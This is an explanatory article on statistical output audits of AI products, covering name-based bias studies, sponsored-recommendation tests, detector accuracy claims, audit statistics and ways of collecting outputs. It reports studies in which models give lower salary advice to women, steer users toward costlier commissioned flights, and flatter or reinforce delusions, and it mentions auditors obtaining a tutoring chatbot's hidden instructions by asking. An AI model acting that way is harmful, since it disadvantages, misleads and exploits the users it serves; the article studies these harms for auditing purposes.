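# Statistical audits of AI products for discrimination, self-serving recommendations and unsupported claims of fitness for purpose

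## What an output audit is

An output audit of an AI product is a planned collection and statistical analysis of many of its outputs. The auditor sends the product requests, records the answers, and tests the whole set for harmful patterns that no single customer could see. This does not require access to the product's internal workings. Regulators, academics, journalists and the businesses that sell AI products all carry out such audits. The method developed from tests for racial discrimination in housing and hiring.

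One such harm is advice that changes with a person's sex or race. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four language models what salary a job candidate should aim for. Their 80,000 queries described male and female candidates who differed only in first name and pronouns. All four models recommended higher targets for the men. The average gap ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A woman who gets the lower figure has no reason to find it odd, because she never sees the advice a man with the same qualifications would have received.

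An AI product's advice can also favour whoever pays the seller. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory simulation, setting up 23 models as flight-booking assistants for a company that earns commission from certain airlines. The company's instructions suggested favouring those airlines, and 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much.

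Other products do not do the job. The American company Workado advertised a tool for telling AI-written text from human writing as "98 percent" accurate. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that independent testing had found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text, which is close to what guessing would achieve. Workado settled, and the FTC's final order forbids it to make such claims without competent and reliable evidence.

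### Who can see what

The supplier is the business that offers an AI product to consumers. Often two businesses share that role, with the developer training the underlying model and the operator deploying it. A travel site, for instance, might rent a model from an AI company, add its own instructions and flight data, and offer the result as a booking assistant. The consumer is the person who asks the assistant for a flight. The auditor is whoever tests the assistant, and may work for the supplier, a regulator or neither.

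The developer knows how it trained the model and how the model performed in the developer's own tests, but it may know nothing of the travel site's commission deals. The operator knows the deals, wrote the instructions and can keep records of the conversations, but these alone don't show how the assistant treats people. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026), which proposes a method for auditing travel assistants, describes a hypothetical compliance officer whose board asks whether the company's assistant steers travellers toward high-commission bookings. She can report that the share of visitors who book has gone up by 3.1 percent, but she can't answer the board's question because nobody has compared the assistant's advice with what it would have said if there were no commission to earn.

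Consumers see little beyond their own conversations. Regulators can often compel a company to hand over data and code, but *Auditing algorithms*, a discussion paper from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, observes that companies deploying these systems usually know more about them than the regulators who supervise them. Outside researchers tend to have the least access of any auditor. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) points out that they can often only send requests and read the replies. With that access, Harvey and her co-authors found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, gave worse answers to questions written in minoritised dialects of English.

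Rufus is a finished product, but Born and colleagues queried models through developer interfaces (APIs), and Wu and colleagues built their own booking scenario. Both sets of results describe models under test conditions, and a company's app may behave differently once the operator has added its own instructions, search tools and filters. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations by popular chatbots, considers whether an API can stand in for the consumer version.

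### How it differs from other checks

The DRCF distinguishes three kinds of audit. Governance audits check policies and documents, empirical audits measure a system's inputs and outputs, and technical audits examine data and source code. An output audit is an empirical audit.

Someone reviewing the paperwork would ask the operator for its commission policy and evidence that staff follow it. The advice could still be skewed even if the policy is excellent. Liu notes that companies write internal rules, such as not mentioning high-commission options first, and that these rules can fail unnoticed when the model's behaviour drifts.

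Someone inspecting the internals would read the operator's instructions and any code that ranks the flights. Australia's competition regulator did this with the hotel site Trivago and found that its ranking gave extra weight to hotels that paid higher commission. This kind of inspection can uncover the cause of a problem, which the DRCF says an empirical audit generally cannot. But outsiders rarely get the access it requires, and a language model may have no line of code that sets the preference. *Algorithms* (2021), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says that outsiders can identify potentially problematic systems without the code or the data, but that a regulator needs a fuller audit to establish how a system works and whether the company has broken the law.

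Benchmarks are more like output audits, since both involve asking many questions and counting the answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models' abilities. Travel-planning benchmarks, for example, score an itinerary against a reference solution. They include no commission, so a model could score perfectly and still steer every customer toward the option that paid a commission once one was offered. Benchmarks and audits differ less when the claim being tested is about accuracy. Checking Workado's detector requires running it on texts of known origin, just as in a benchmark, and the important decision is which texts to use. The FTC alleged that Workado's model had learned to classify only academic writing, while the company was selling it for general use. A benchmark of student essays could have missed that fault.

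Operators also run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a service to different customers and see which one sells more. A misleading recommendation that leads to a sale counts as a success in such a test.

An investigation of a complaint reconstructs what happened to one customer. It works well when the customer can tell that something went wrong. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a dubious video that YouTube recommends to one viewer. The recommendation could have many causes, and it is a public problem only if it is part of a widespread pattern.

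### From housing tests to chatbots

British researchers were sending out matched job applications by 1970. In the United States, economists at the Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In a paired test, two testers of different races with similar manners and stories ask about the same home. If landlords repeatedly treat testers of one race worse, race is the likely explanation.

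Two human testers, however, always differ in more than race, and testers who know a study's purpose may behave in ways that produce the result they expect. Testers are also expensive, so samples stay small and one badly matched pair can distort the findings.

Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), avoided these difficulties by sending résumés instead of people. They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, randomly giving half of them distinctively White names and half distinctively African-American names. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested and dropped the ones that respondents misidentified. Applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with African-American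 names about 15. The same résumé sometimes had a White name and sometimes an African-American one, so differences in skill could not explain the gap.

Computers had meanwhile become intermediaries themselves. Sandvig and colleagues open with SABRE, the reservation system that American Airlines built in the 1960s and that travel agents across the country came to use. Agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so the airline put one of its own there, even when it was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Its president told Congress that the airline had built the system in order to display its own flights preferentially. By 2013 Latanya Sweeney had shown that Google advertisements were 25 percent more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for White-sounding ones, a finding that lecture slides from Penn HCI place near the start of AI auditing.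 A year later Sandvig and colleagues proposed a general programme of audits for online platforms. They noted that these audits would examine a particular platform, whereas the housing studies had estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, with little interest in any individual landlord.

Auditing chatbots also required repeating each question, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked for advice involving a named person, such as how much to offer that person for a used bicycle. They combined 42 question templates with 40 names and repeated each combination 100 times, which gave 168,000 answers from their main model, GPT-4. The answers were least favourable for names associated with Black women. The later *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) instead varies the names of the physicians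 the model chooses from.

Some of these audits find no gap. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who chose their analysis in advance and varied names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

### The statistical vocabulary

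An auditor never sees every answer a product will give, so they collect some, called a sample, and use them to draw conclusions about the rest. A rate is the share of the sample with some feature, such as recommending a sponsored flight. Two rates will nearly always differ a little by chance, and auditors use most of the statistics in an audit to decide whether chance is a good enough explanation for the difference.

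In Liu's travel audit, a simulated traveller, made up of a language model and a fixed decision rule, considered each travel package twice, once after reading a sales message from an assistant that knew about the commission and once after reading a plain factual description. The decisions differed in 8 of 270 such pairs, and in all 8 the traveller accepted the package only after the sales message.

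The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no real effect, which here means that the sales message makes no difference. If that is true, each of the 8 changes was as likely to go one way as the other, and the chance that all 8 go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value does not measure the size of an effect, and it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

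Statistical power is the probability that an audit will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A small audit may have too little power, so its failure to find a significant effect doesn't show that there is none. Suppose the sales message changes 3 decisions in every 100, always in the seller's favour. To get a p-value below 0.05, the auditor needs at least 6 changes, since 5 in the same direction give about 0.06. The chance of seeing 6 or more is roughly 26 percent with 143 pairs and about 82 percent with 270. Liu's planned sample was 143 pairs, and it showed a gap of 3.5 percentage points for this traveller, which was not significant. The 270 pairs came from a later extension, which makes the result somewhat weaker evidence than if that sample size had been planned from the start, because testing a second time raises the chance of a false positive. When a different language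 model played the traveller, the gap was 7.69 points, and 143 pairs were enough to detect it (p = 0.003).

A confidence interval gives a range for the size of an effect. Researchers compute a 95 percent interval by a method that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. Born and colleagues, pooling their four models, put the salary gap at $5,820 with an interval from $5,547 to $6,092. This interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for the choice of models. With gaps as far apart as $1,594 and $15,915, another mix of models would have produced another average. Born and colleagues put more weight on the direction of the gap, which was the same in all four models.

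### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A real difference between groups is not necessarily unlawful. US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Both concern protected characteristics, which are traits on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex or age.

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender that charged women higher interest because they were women would be a clear example.

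Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the rule disproportionately excluded Black employees and the company could not show that the diploma was relevant to the job.

It is less clear which of the two a name audit detects. Salinas and colleagues argue that it bears on disparate impact, because the auditor varies names, which are correlated with race, rather than race itself. On that reading, a gap counts as discrimination only if nothing justifies it, and even an unjustified gap may be legal outside areas such as employment, credit and housing. They acknowledge that some legal scholars disagree. Born and colleagues take a harder line on their own results. They call it "a form of discrimination"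 to advise people by the averages of their group when those people have said nothing about their own preferences, even if the averages are accurate.

Their evidence avoids part of the objection about names. In a first study of 6,000 queries, the candidates stated their gender outright, and the amount advised for men was still $2,408 higher. Intent is harder to establish. Salinas and colleagues describe disparate treatment as intentional, but training can produce such a gap without anyone at the developer or the operator having chosen it.

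## Why many answers show what one answer cannot

Suppose a retailer's shopping assistant can recommend two kettles, one of them the retailer's own brand. They cost the same and reviewers rate them equally. A customer asks which to buy, and the assistant names the own-brand kettle. That answer is reasonable on its own. But if 600 out of 1,000 customers get it, chance is not a believable explanation for the imbalance.

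The argument from the single answer to the pattern has four premises:

1. Each answer is defensible on its own.
2. The customer never sees the answer that someone else would have got.
3. An unbiased product would produce a distribution of answers that the auditor knows in advance or can measure.
4. A large departure from that distribution needs an explanation other than chance.

If all four hold, only someone who collects many answers can find the bias. None of them holds everywhere.

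### Answers that look fine one at a time

A single answer is easier to defend when the question leaves room for judgement, as with a salary target or a choice of kettle, than when it is a matter of fact. A student who wrote their own essay knows that Workado's detector is wrong to label it machine-written. But the student can't work out the detector's error rate from one wrong label, which is compatible with both the 98 percent accuracy that the company advertised and the 53 percent that the FTC alleged. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) makes the related point that mistakes by AI tools that teachers use for marking and lesson plans "would not be isolated errors", because they reflect statistical properties of the system.

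Sometimes one answer is enough to start an investigation without statistics, as it would be if an assistant told a customer that it recommends cheaper products to women because they are women.

Customers also have little to compare their answers with. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a guide for Europe's public equality bodies, notes that victims of automated discrimination may not realise they have lost out, partly because they have fewer chances to compare prices or promotions with other people. The Royal Statistical Society adds that in financial advice, a small change in what a user types can change the recommendation without the user knowing. Chatbot users who change the name in their question and get a different answer learn almost nothing from it, because the answer may vary even when the question stays the same.

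Collecting striking examples from many users doesn't solve this. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of a manual for American judges, use coin tosses to explain why. A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, so ten heads in the first ten tosses would be strong evidence of a biased coin. But such a run is likely to occur somewhere in a few thousand tosses. People who post their strangest conversations online are similarly selecting unusual results from a large number. An auditor avoids this by deciding beforehand what to ask and counting every answer.

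### What an unbiased product would do

Sometimes the auditor knows the right distribution from an outside source. Kaye and Stern's example is the 1968 trial of the paediatrician Benjamin Spock on a charge of conspiring to violate the Military Service Act. The court clerk selected a panel of 350 potential jurors, and only 102 were women. A random draw from a population that is half female would give about 175. The probability that such a draw would differ from 175 by 73 or more, in either direction, is about 4 in a quadrillion. Even 155 women would have given a p-value of only about 0.04.

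One half is not an entirely safe benchmark for the kettles, because an unbiased assistant might not recommend each one equally often. It might always name whichever kettle comes first in the list, and so recommend the own-brand one 1,000 times out of 1,000 without any preference for the retailer. The auditor can correct for this habit by randomising the order, but the retailer may still dispute the judgement that the kettles are equally good.

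Often there is no correct distribution to check answers against, but an auditor can compare rates measured under two conditions. For example, nobody can say how often a travel assistant should recommend a given hotel, but an auditor can compare how often it does so when the hotel pays a commission and when it doesn't. Born and colleagues likewise compared salary advice for men and women without deciding what the correct salary was.

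Records of ordinary use rarely contain such a comparison, so someone has to create the missing condition deliberately. The Royal Statistical Society warns that observed outputs alone do not show how a system would behave under other conditions, and that firms often have little incentive to produce evidence of harm.

### Six in ten, 60 in 100, 600 in 1,000

Assume now that the auditor has settled these matters, so that an unbiased assistant would name each kettle with probability one half, independently each time. The probability of exactly k own-brand answers out of n is then:

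P(k) = n! / [k! (n − k)!] × (1/2)ⁿ

For 6 own-brand answers out of 10, the two-sided p-value is the probability of 6 or more (0.377) plus the probability of 4 or fewer (also 0.377), or about 0.75. An unbiased assistant would produce a split at least this uneven about three times out of four.

| Answers collected | Own-brand answers | Two-sided p-value | Fewest own-brand answers above half with p below 0.05 |
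|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.057 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 600 | about 3 in 10 billion | 532 |

The own-brand share is 60 percent in every row, but chance is less likely to produce it as the number of answers grows. The share's standard deviation, which measures how far it typically strays from one half by chance, is 0.5/√n for n answers, or about 16 percentage points for 10 answers, 5 for 100 and 1.6 for 1,000. Kaye and Stern write that a chance pattern is "likely to wash out when more data are collected", while a real preference remains.

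The middle row is hard to interpret because the audit was too small. The difference between 60 and 61 own-brand answers should not decide whether the assistant is cleared or condemned. If the assistant's true own-brand rate is 60 percent, an audit of 100 answers has only a 46 percent chance of finding the 61 or more needed for a significant result. With 200 answers, the chance of a significant result rises to nearly 80 percent.

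### How many answers an audit needs

An auditor can work out the sample size before sending any requests. To tell two measured rates apart, the number of answers needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and 0.84 to a power of 80 percent. Telling 50 percent from 55 percent takes about 1,560 answers per group, and telling 50 percent from 51 percent takes about 39,000. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so a gap one fifth the size needs about 25 times as many answers.

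An audit needs far more answers when it must also measure the benchmark. If the auditor already knows that the unbiased rate is 50 percent, detecting a true rate of 55 percent takes about 780 answers in total, compared with 3,120 for the two groups together. Analysing matched pairs of requests can also reduce the number needed.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent and come from the questions the auditor cares about. Asking about the same two kettles 39,000 times would measure the assistant's preference between those kettles very precisely but reveal little about its preferences among toasters. Kaye and Stern also point out that a larger sample does not correct a faulty design. If the auditor always lists the own-brand kettle first, more answers will not separate a preference for the brand from a preference for the first item listed.

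### Small shifts, large numbers

Whether it is worth sending 78,000 requests to detect a one-point shift depends on how many people use the AI product. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred of them, or 12 million people, asks each week for a recommendation between two equally good products. If the AI recommended one of the products 51 percent of the time instead of 50, that would redirect 120,000 recommendations a week, or more than 6 million a year.

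No customer would notice, and few would lose anything if the products were equally good, but the rival manufacturer would lose sales. Kaye and Stern give a similar example from damages claims, where losing half a percentage point of revenue to a competitor's illegal conduct matters if total revenue is large.

A statistically significant difference can also be trivial. Kaye and Stern imagine a company that hires 52 percent of its male applicants and 49 percent of its female applicants. With about 2,200 applicants of each sex, that three-point gap is significant at the 5 percent level. With 100,000 of each, the p-value would be tiny even though the gap is the same. Auditors therefore need to report the size of a difference, with its confidence interval, alongside any p-value.

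The size of a gap depends on how it is measured. Selection rates of 5 percent and 1 percent are only four percentage points apart, but people in the second group are one fifth as likely to be selected. Statistics can't determine how large a gap the law should tolerate, and European courts have seldom named a figure. Mittelstadt lists the phrases they use instead, such as "considerably more" and "far more".

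### When pooled figures mislead

For the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of the 8,442 men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35 percent of the 4,321 women. Chance could not plausibly explain the gap. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined the figures in 1975 and found that women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. After accounting for department, they found a small bias in favour of women.

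The six largest departments show how this happens. Together they admitted 45 percent of men and 30 percent of women. But one of them admitted 82 percent of women and 62 percent of men, and in the other five the rates for men and women differed by no more than about five points. Just over half of the men had applied to the two departments that were easiest to get into, compared with 7 percent of the women. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within the groups that make up the pool.

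Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, correct for it by giving both sexes the same mix of departments. They multiply the men's admission rate in each department by that department's total number of applicants, add up the results and divide by all 4,526 applicants:

(0.62 × 933 + 0.63 × 585 + 0.37 × 918 + 0.33 × 792 + 0.28 × 584 + 0.06 × 714) / 4,526 = 39 percent

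The same calculation with the women's rates gives 43 percent. Many retellings add that someone sued Berkeley over the original figures, but according to *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) there was no such court case.

An auditor who works from records of real conversations can make the Berkeley mistake. Suppose older customers mostly ask about kettles and younger ones about laptops, and the retailer's own brand is strong only in kettles. The pooled records will show older customers getting more own-brand recommendations, even if the assistant treats both groups alike on each product. The auditor can avoid this problem by sending identical questions on behalf of both groups. Pooling the answers can still hide unequal treatment, because if the assistant favours older customers on one topic and younger customers on another, the two gaps may cancel out.

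Splitting the data can also mislead. Berkeley's applicants chose their own departments, but suppose a careers assistant steers women toward lower-paid jobs and then gives the same salary advice to everyone who asks about a particular job. An auditor who compared men and women only within each job would find no gap, because the harm is in how the assistant sorted them. To choose the right comparison, the auditor needs to know how people came to be in each group, which can't be learned from the figures alone.

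### From the group to one customer

Of the 1,000 kettle customers, 600 got the own-brand recommendation, where about 500 were expected. If the bias only moved people toward the own brand, it changed roughly 100 answers, but nobody can tell which ones. The chance that it changed the answer for any one of the 600 is about one in six.

More generally, the probability is (a − b)/a, where a is the rate with the bias and b the rate without it. It exceeds one half only when the bias more than doubles the rate, which is impossible if the rate without the bias is already 50 percent. Even if the assistant named the own-brand kettle every time, half of the customers would have got the same answer without the bias, so no customer could show from these figures that the bias had more likely than not affected her.

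An auditor has a better chance of proving that bias changed one person's answer when an unbiased product would rarely give that answer. Suppose an auditor sends one traveller's exact question to a booking assistant many times. The assistant recommends a certain hotel in 90 percent of its answers when the hotel pays commission and in 10 percent when it doesn't. If the assistant recommended that hotel to the traveller while the hotel was paying commission, then on the same assumption the probability that commission changed the answer is 8 in 9. The calculation holds only if the auditor tests the product as it was on the day the traveller used it.

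European discrimination law also distinguishes group evidence from individual proof. Mittelstadt explains that claimants in direct discrimination cases must show that they were personally treated unfavourably because of a protected characteristic. A claim of indirect discrimination, a rough European counterpart of disparate impact, can rest on statistics. Statistics may also support a direct claim by revealing an unlawful pattern, or help shift the burden of proof to the business. But the claimant first has to find out what the system told many other people, and the supplier may never have recorded their sex or ethnicity. An auditor can test the system with invented customers and choose those traits, but invented customers cannot bring a claim.

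### Who or what caused the pattern

Ruling out chance does not rule out any other explanation. In *Mapes Casino v. Maryland Casualty*, a casino that suspected its employees of theft showed that its craps tables had kept 6 percent over 18 months instead of the expected 20 percent. The court accepted that something was wrong at the tables, but not that these employees were responsible, because other kinds of cheating could have produced the same shortfall. In *Coleman v. Quaker Oats*, an age discrimination case, the disparity had a p-value of 3 in 100 billion. As Kaye and Stern recount, the company never claimed that the disparity arose by chance, and it disappeared once the analysis included other relevant variables.

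The assistant may favour the own-brand kettle because the retailer instructed it to, because the developer's training data mentioned the brand more often, or because the retailer wrote a better product description. An auditor can test some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the auditor swaps the two kettles' descriptions and the assistant still prefers the own-brand name, the description is not the cause. These tests would not show whether anyone at the retailer wanted the preference, or knew about it and left it in place. To find that out, an investigator would need the assistant's instructions, the retailer's test records and its internal messages.

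## Ways of collecting a product's outputs

There are five main ways to collect a product's outputs. An auditor can send requests to the model through the API, which developers use to reach it from their own software. The auditor can also run automated browser sessions on the consumer product itself, usually a website or app, or create simulated users, whose accounts build up a history as they use the product. Consumers can donate conversations they have already had, and the supplier can search its own logs.

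| Source | Who can use it | What it captures | What it misses | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API requests | Anyone with a developer account | The model, under settings the auditor chooses | Whatever the supplier adds between the model and the customer | Some products have no API |
| Automated sessions | Almost anyone, slowly | The answer a new customer would see | Customers' histories | Rate limits and terms of service |
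| Simulated users | Well-resourced teams | Responses to a user's traits and past behaviour | The variety of human behaviour | Account suspensions and terms of service |
| Donated conversations | Researchers with donors' consent | Real questions and real histories | What another person would have been told | Privacy, payment and unrepresentative donors |
| Supplier's logs | The supplier, and regulators with the power to demand them | All recorded use | Conditions that never occurred | Privacy and commercial secrecy |

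### Requests through the API

API requests are fast and cheap, and the auditor can specify the model and its settings. Born and colleagues asked 80,000 salary questions, which would have been impractical to type into a website. But API requests bypass the consumer product's hidden instructions, search tools and filters, along with any stored memories and any router that selects the model.

If a product has no API, an auditor can sometimes build a copy by giving the product's hidden instructions to the same underlying model. Harvey and colleagues got a realistic-looking set of instructions from Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, by asking for them. They advise against relying on a copy when the auditor doesn't know the instructions or the underlying model, and they recommend checking any copy against a small manual audit of the original. A copy of Khanmigo would lack the real product's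 calculator, so its arithmetic mistakes wouldn't be evidence that Khanmigo makes the same ones. Amazon built Rufus on a custom model, so Harvey and colleagues entered their questions by hand in the Amazon app.

### Comparing the API with what consumers see

In September 2026 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ran the audit reported in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. They took 117 requests for product recommendations that real people had typed to chatbots and submitted each one three times under each of five conditions: the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the API for each, and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with some search results. The 1,755 attempts produced 1,536 responses. Nearly all the missing responses were AI Overviews, because only 134 of 351 Google searches gave an overview that the researchers could recover.

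Each session on a chatbot's website started logged out, in a fresh browser, from a Dutch residential internet address. After capturing the answer, the software sent the same question to the API, typically within a fifth of a second.

The three consumer products presented their advice very differently. Among responses that named a product, 79 percent of ChatGPT's stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", compared with 7 percent of Gemini's and 2 percent of those from AI Overviews. ChatGPT also called some product the best in 73 percent of these responses, compared with 43 percent for Gemini and 48 percent for AI Overviews. A language model labelled the responses, after the researchers had compared its labels with human ones.

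The answers also changed when the researchers repeated a question. For 27 to 40 percent of questions, depending on the product, the three answers differed in whether they called anything the best. For 21 percent of questions on ChatGPT, 15 percent on Gemini and 5 percent on AI Overviews, they differed in whether they expressed a first-person preference.

The researchers measured the overlap between two lists of recommended products by dividing the number of products the lists share by the number of distinct products in both lists together. Two lists of three products with one in common contain five distinct products, so they overlap by 20 percent. Between repetitions, the average overlap was 17.8 percent for ChatGPT, 28.7 percent for Gemini and 42.1 percent for AI Overviews. These figures are somewhat too low, because "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" counted as different products. Even so,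 repeated ChatGPT answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from AI Overviews.

The researchers used the same measure to compare the websites each answer cited. The average overlap between the product's website and its API was 12.0 percent for ChatGPT and 14.8 percent for Gemini. In 60.9 percent of the ChatGPT pairs, the two answers cited no website in common.

Some of this mismatch is ordinary variation. When the researchers repeated a question, the cited sites overlapped by 26.0 percent on the ChatGPT website and by 37.9 percent through the API. The overlap between the website and the API should be near those figures if the two are interchangeable, but it is well below them. Changes in search results over time can't explain the shortfall, because the researchers sent each pair of website and API requests a fraction of a second apart, but repeated questions hours apart.

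Manufacturers' sites such as nvidia.com and asus.com appeared as sources more often through the ChatGPT API, while technology publications appeared more often on ChatGPT's website. An audit that used only the API would therefore overstate how often ChatGPT users see a manufacturer cited as a source.

The audit doesn't show why the websites and the API gave different sources. The researchers chose API models to match the websites as closely as they could, but the logged-out ChatGPT site doesn't show which model is answering. They also compared only the sources and took their lists of recommended products only from the websites, so the audit doesn't show whether the API would have recommended different products.

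### Whether the auditor can correct for the gap

Other studies have found that the answers themselves differ between the API and the chatbot website. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by putting identical test questions to them both ways. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking did better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 against 91.5 percent) but worse on the website (90.8 against 93.9 percent). Both gaps are small for a sample of 200 questions, but a buyer who wanted the less biased product would have chosen GPT 5.4 Thinking based on the API scores and GPT 5.3 Instant based on the website scores.

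The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the website. They added publicly circulating versions of the suppliers' hidden instructions, but the average absolute gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings that control randomness did not significantly affect accuracy.

An auditor can't apply a standard correction for the gap between API and website outputs, because its direction varies. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations in which a language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Through the API, ChatGPT-4o flattered the user, reinforced delusions and otherwise behaved harmfully almost twice as much as it did on the website. ChatGPT-5 behaved worse on the website, but the difference was smaller. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) tested seven models both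 ways with psychological questionnaires and found less hostility through the API.

API results are still good evidence about the configuration the auditor tested. A travel company choosing a model to build on will use the API itself, so it needs to know how the model behaves there.

### The cost of testing the consumer product

Testing the consumer product is much slower. Research assistants working with Kirgis copied messages into ChatGPT by hand, turn by turn, and the study covers only 56 conversations. Wang, Baumann and colleagues automated their sessions but sent no more than 150 questions every three hours, and paused for two hours whenever they hit a supplier's limit. At that rate, it would take 65 days to send the 78,000 requests needed to detect a shift from 50 to 51 percent, and less than three days to send the 3,120 needed to detect a shift from 50 to 55 percent.

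Automated browsing also carries a legal risk because suppliers' terms of service may restrict it, even for research. Another team may therefore be unable to repeat the audit.

### Simulated users

A fresh, logged-out session shows what a new customer would see. Regular customers may get something else, because some assistants draw on earlier conversations. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 800 people to paste 13 set questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. Tesla appeared in 93 percent of API answers to a question about recommended companies, but in 35 percent of answers from real accounts. Personal histories may not explain the whole difference, since the API also differs from the app in other ways.

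Working with real accounts limits what an auditor can do. People dropped out of pilot tests when the list of questions was longer, and the researchers couldn't choose anyone's account history. Older and younger people also use products differently, so the effect of a person's age is hard to separate from the effect of everything they have done on the account.

Auditors can collect a product's outputs by simulating users. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. A language model, GPT-4o, operated each account using one of 14 personas. Each persona combined demographic details based on census data with a political outlook from Pew Research Center's survey categories. The model read each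 post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

Each persona had 80 accounts, all with the same instructions. Twenty had a profile that matched the persona. In each of the other three groups of 20, the researchers changed one thing that X could observe or infer: the birth date, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location suggested by the internet address. GPT-4o kept acting as the original persona, so a consistent difference between the groups would come from how X responded to the profile.

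An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to measure. Here it was:

τₚ,ₖ = E[Y | C = k, πₚ] − E[Y | C = 0, πₚ]

Here πₚ is the fixed behaviour of persona p, C = k means the account has changed profile k, C = 0 means it has the original profile, and E is the average. Y is an outcome, such as how much larger the share of toxic posts is in X's algorithmic feed (For You) than in the chronological feed of posts from followed accounts (Following). If profile k shows an older age, τ is the resulting change in that difference for the same persona.

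Averaged across personas, the profile changes had little effect. Of 18 estimates, two were significant at the 5 percent level, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But when the researchers estimated the effects for each persona separately, 26 of 252 were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. For each of the six outcomes, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. The same profile change raised exposure to some content for one persona and lowered it for another, so the effects partly cancelled in the average. Because each group had only 20 accounts, the researchers treat the results for individual personas as exploratory.

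The difference between the two feeds was much clearer. Toxic posts made up 3.9 percent of the Following feed and about 5.4 percent of the For You feed, a share 39.2 percent higher. The share of right-leaning posts was 23.3 percent higher in the For You feed, while the share of left-leaning posts did not differ significantly. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm's ranking, because the For You feed also includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow.

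According to *Personas Are Not People* (2026), simulated users with fixed personas behave almost the same way in every situation, whereas real people vary far more. This is a bigger problem for estimating how large the effect is for actual users than for the profile comparison, where the behaviour only has to be the same in all groups and realistic enough for the platform to respond to it. X may also treat newly created accounts differently from established ones.

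To keep their accounts open, the researchers added human-like delays, staggered account creation and automated the email checks that X sometimes required. They consulted a law clinic and cited a 2018 US court decision on breaking a platform's terms of service for research. They stopped the agents from posting to limit the effect on other users. An auditor could adapt the design to a chatbot with memory by giving two accounts the same past conversations and changing only the name on the profile.

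### Conversations donated by consumers

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users who downloaded their histories and donated 138,000 conversations. The researchers paid each donor $5 for the conversations and $2 for a survey, or $2,100 in total, plus small sums for optional files.

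These files also record when each message was sent and which model answered it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used them to study what ChatGPT had stored in its memory, and found entries for 65 of 80 participants. An auditor can use such records to see what the assistant had stored about a person when it advised them. Donors can also report personal traits that a supplier may never have recorded. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, who also gave their age and gender.

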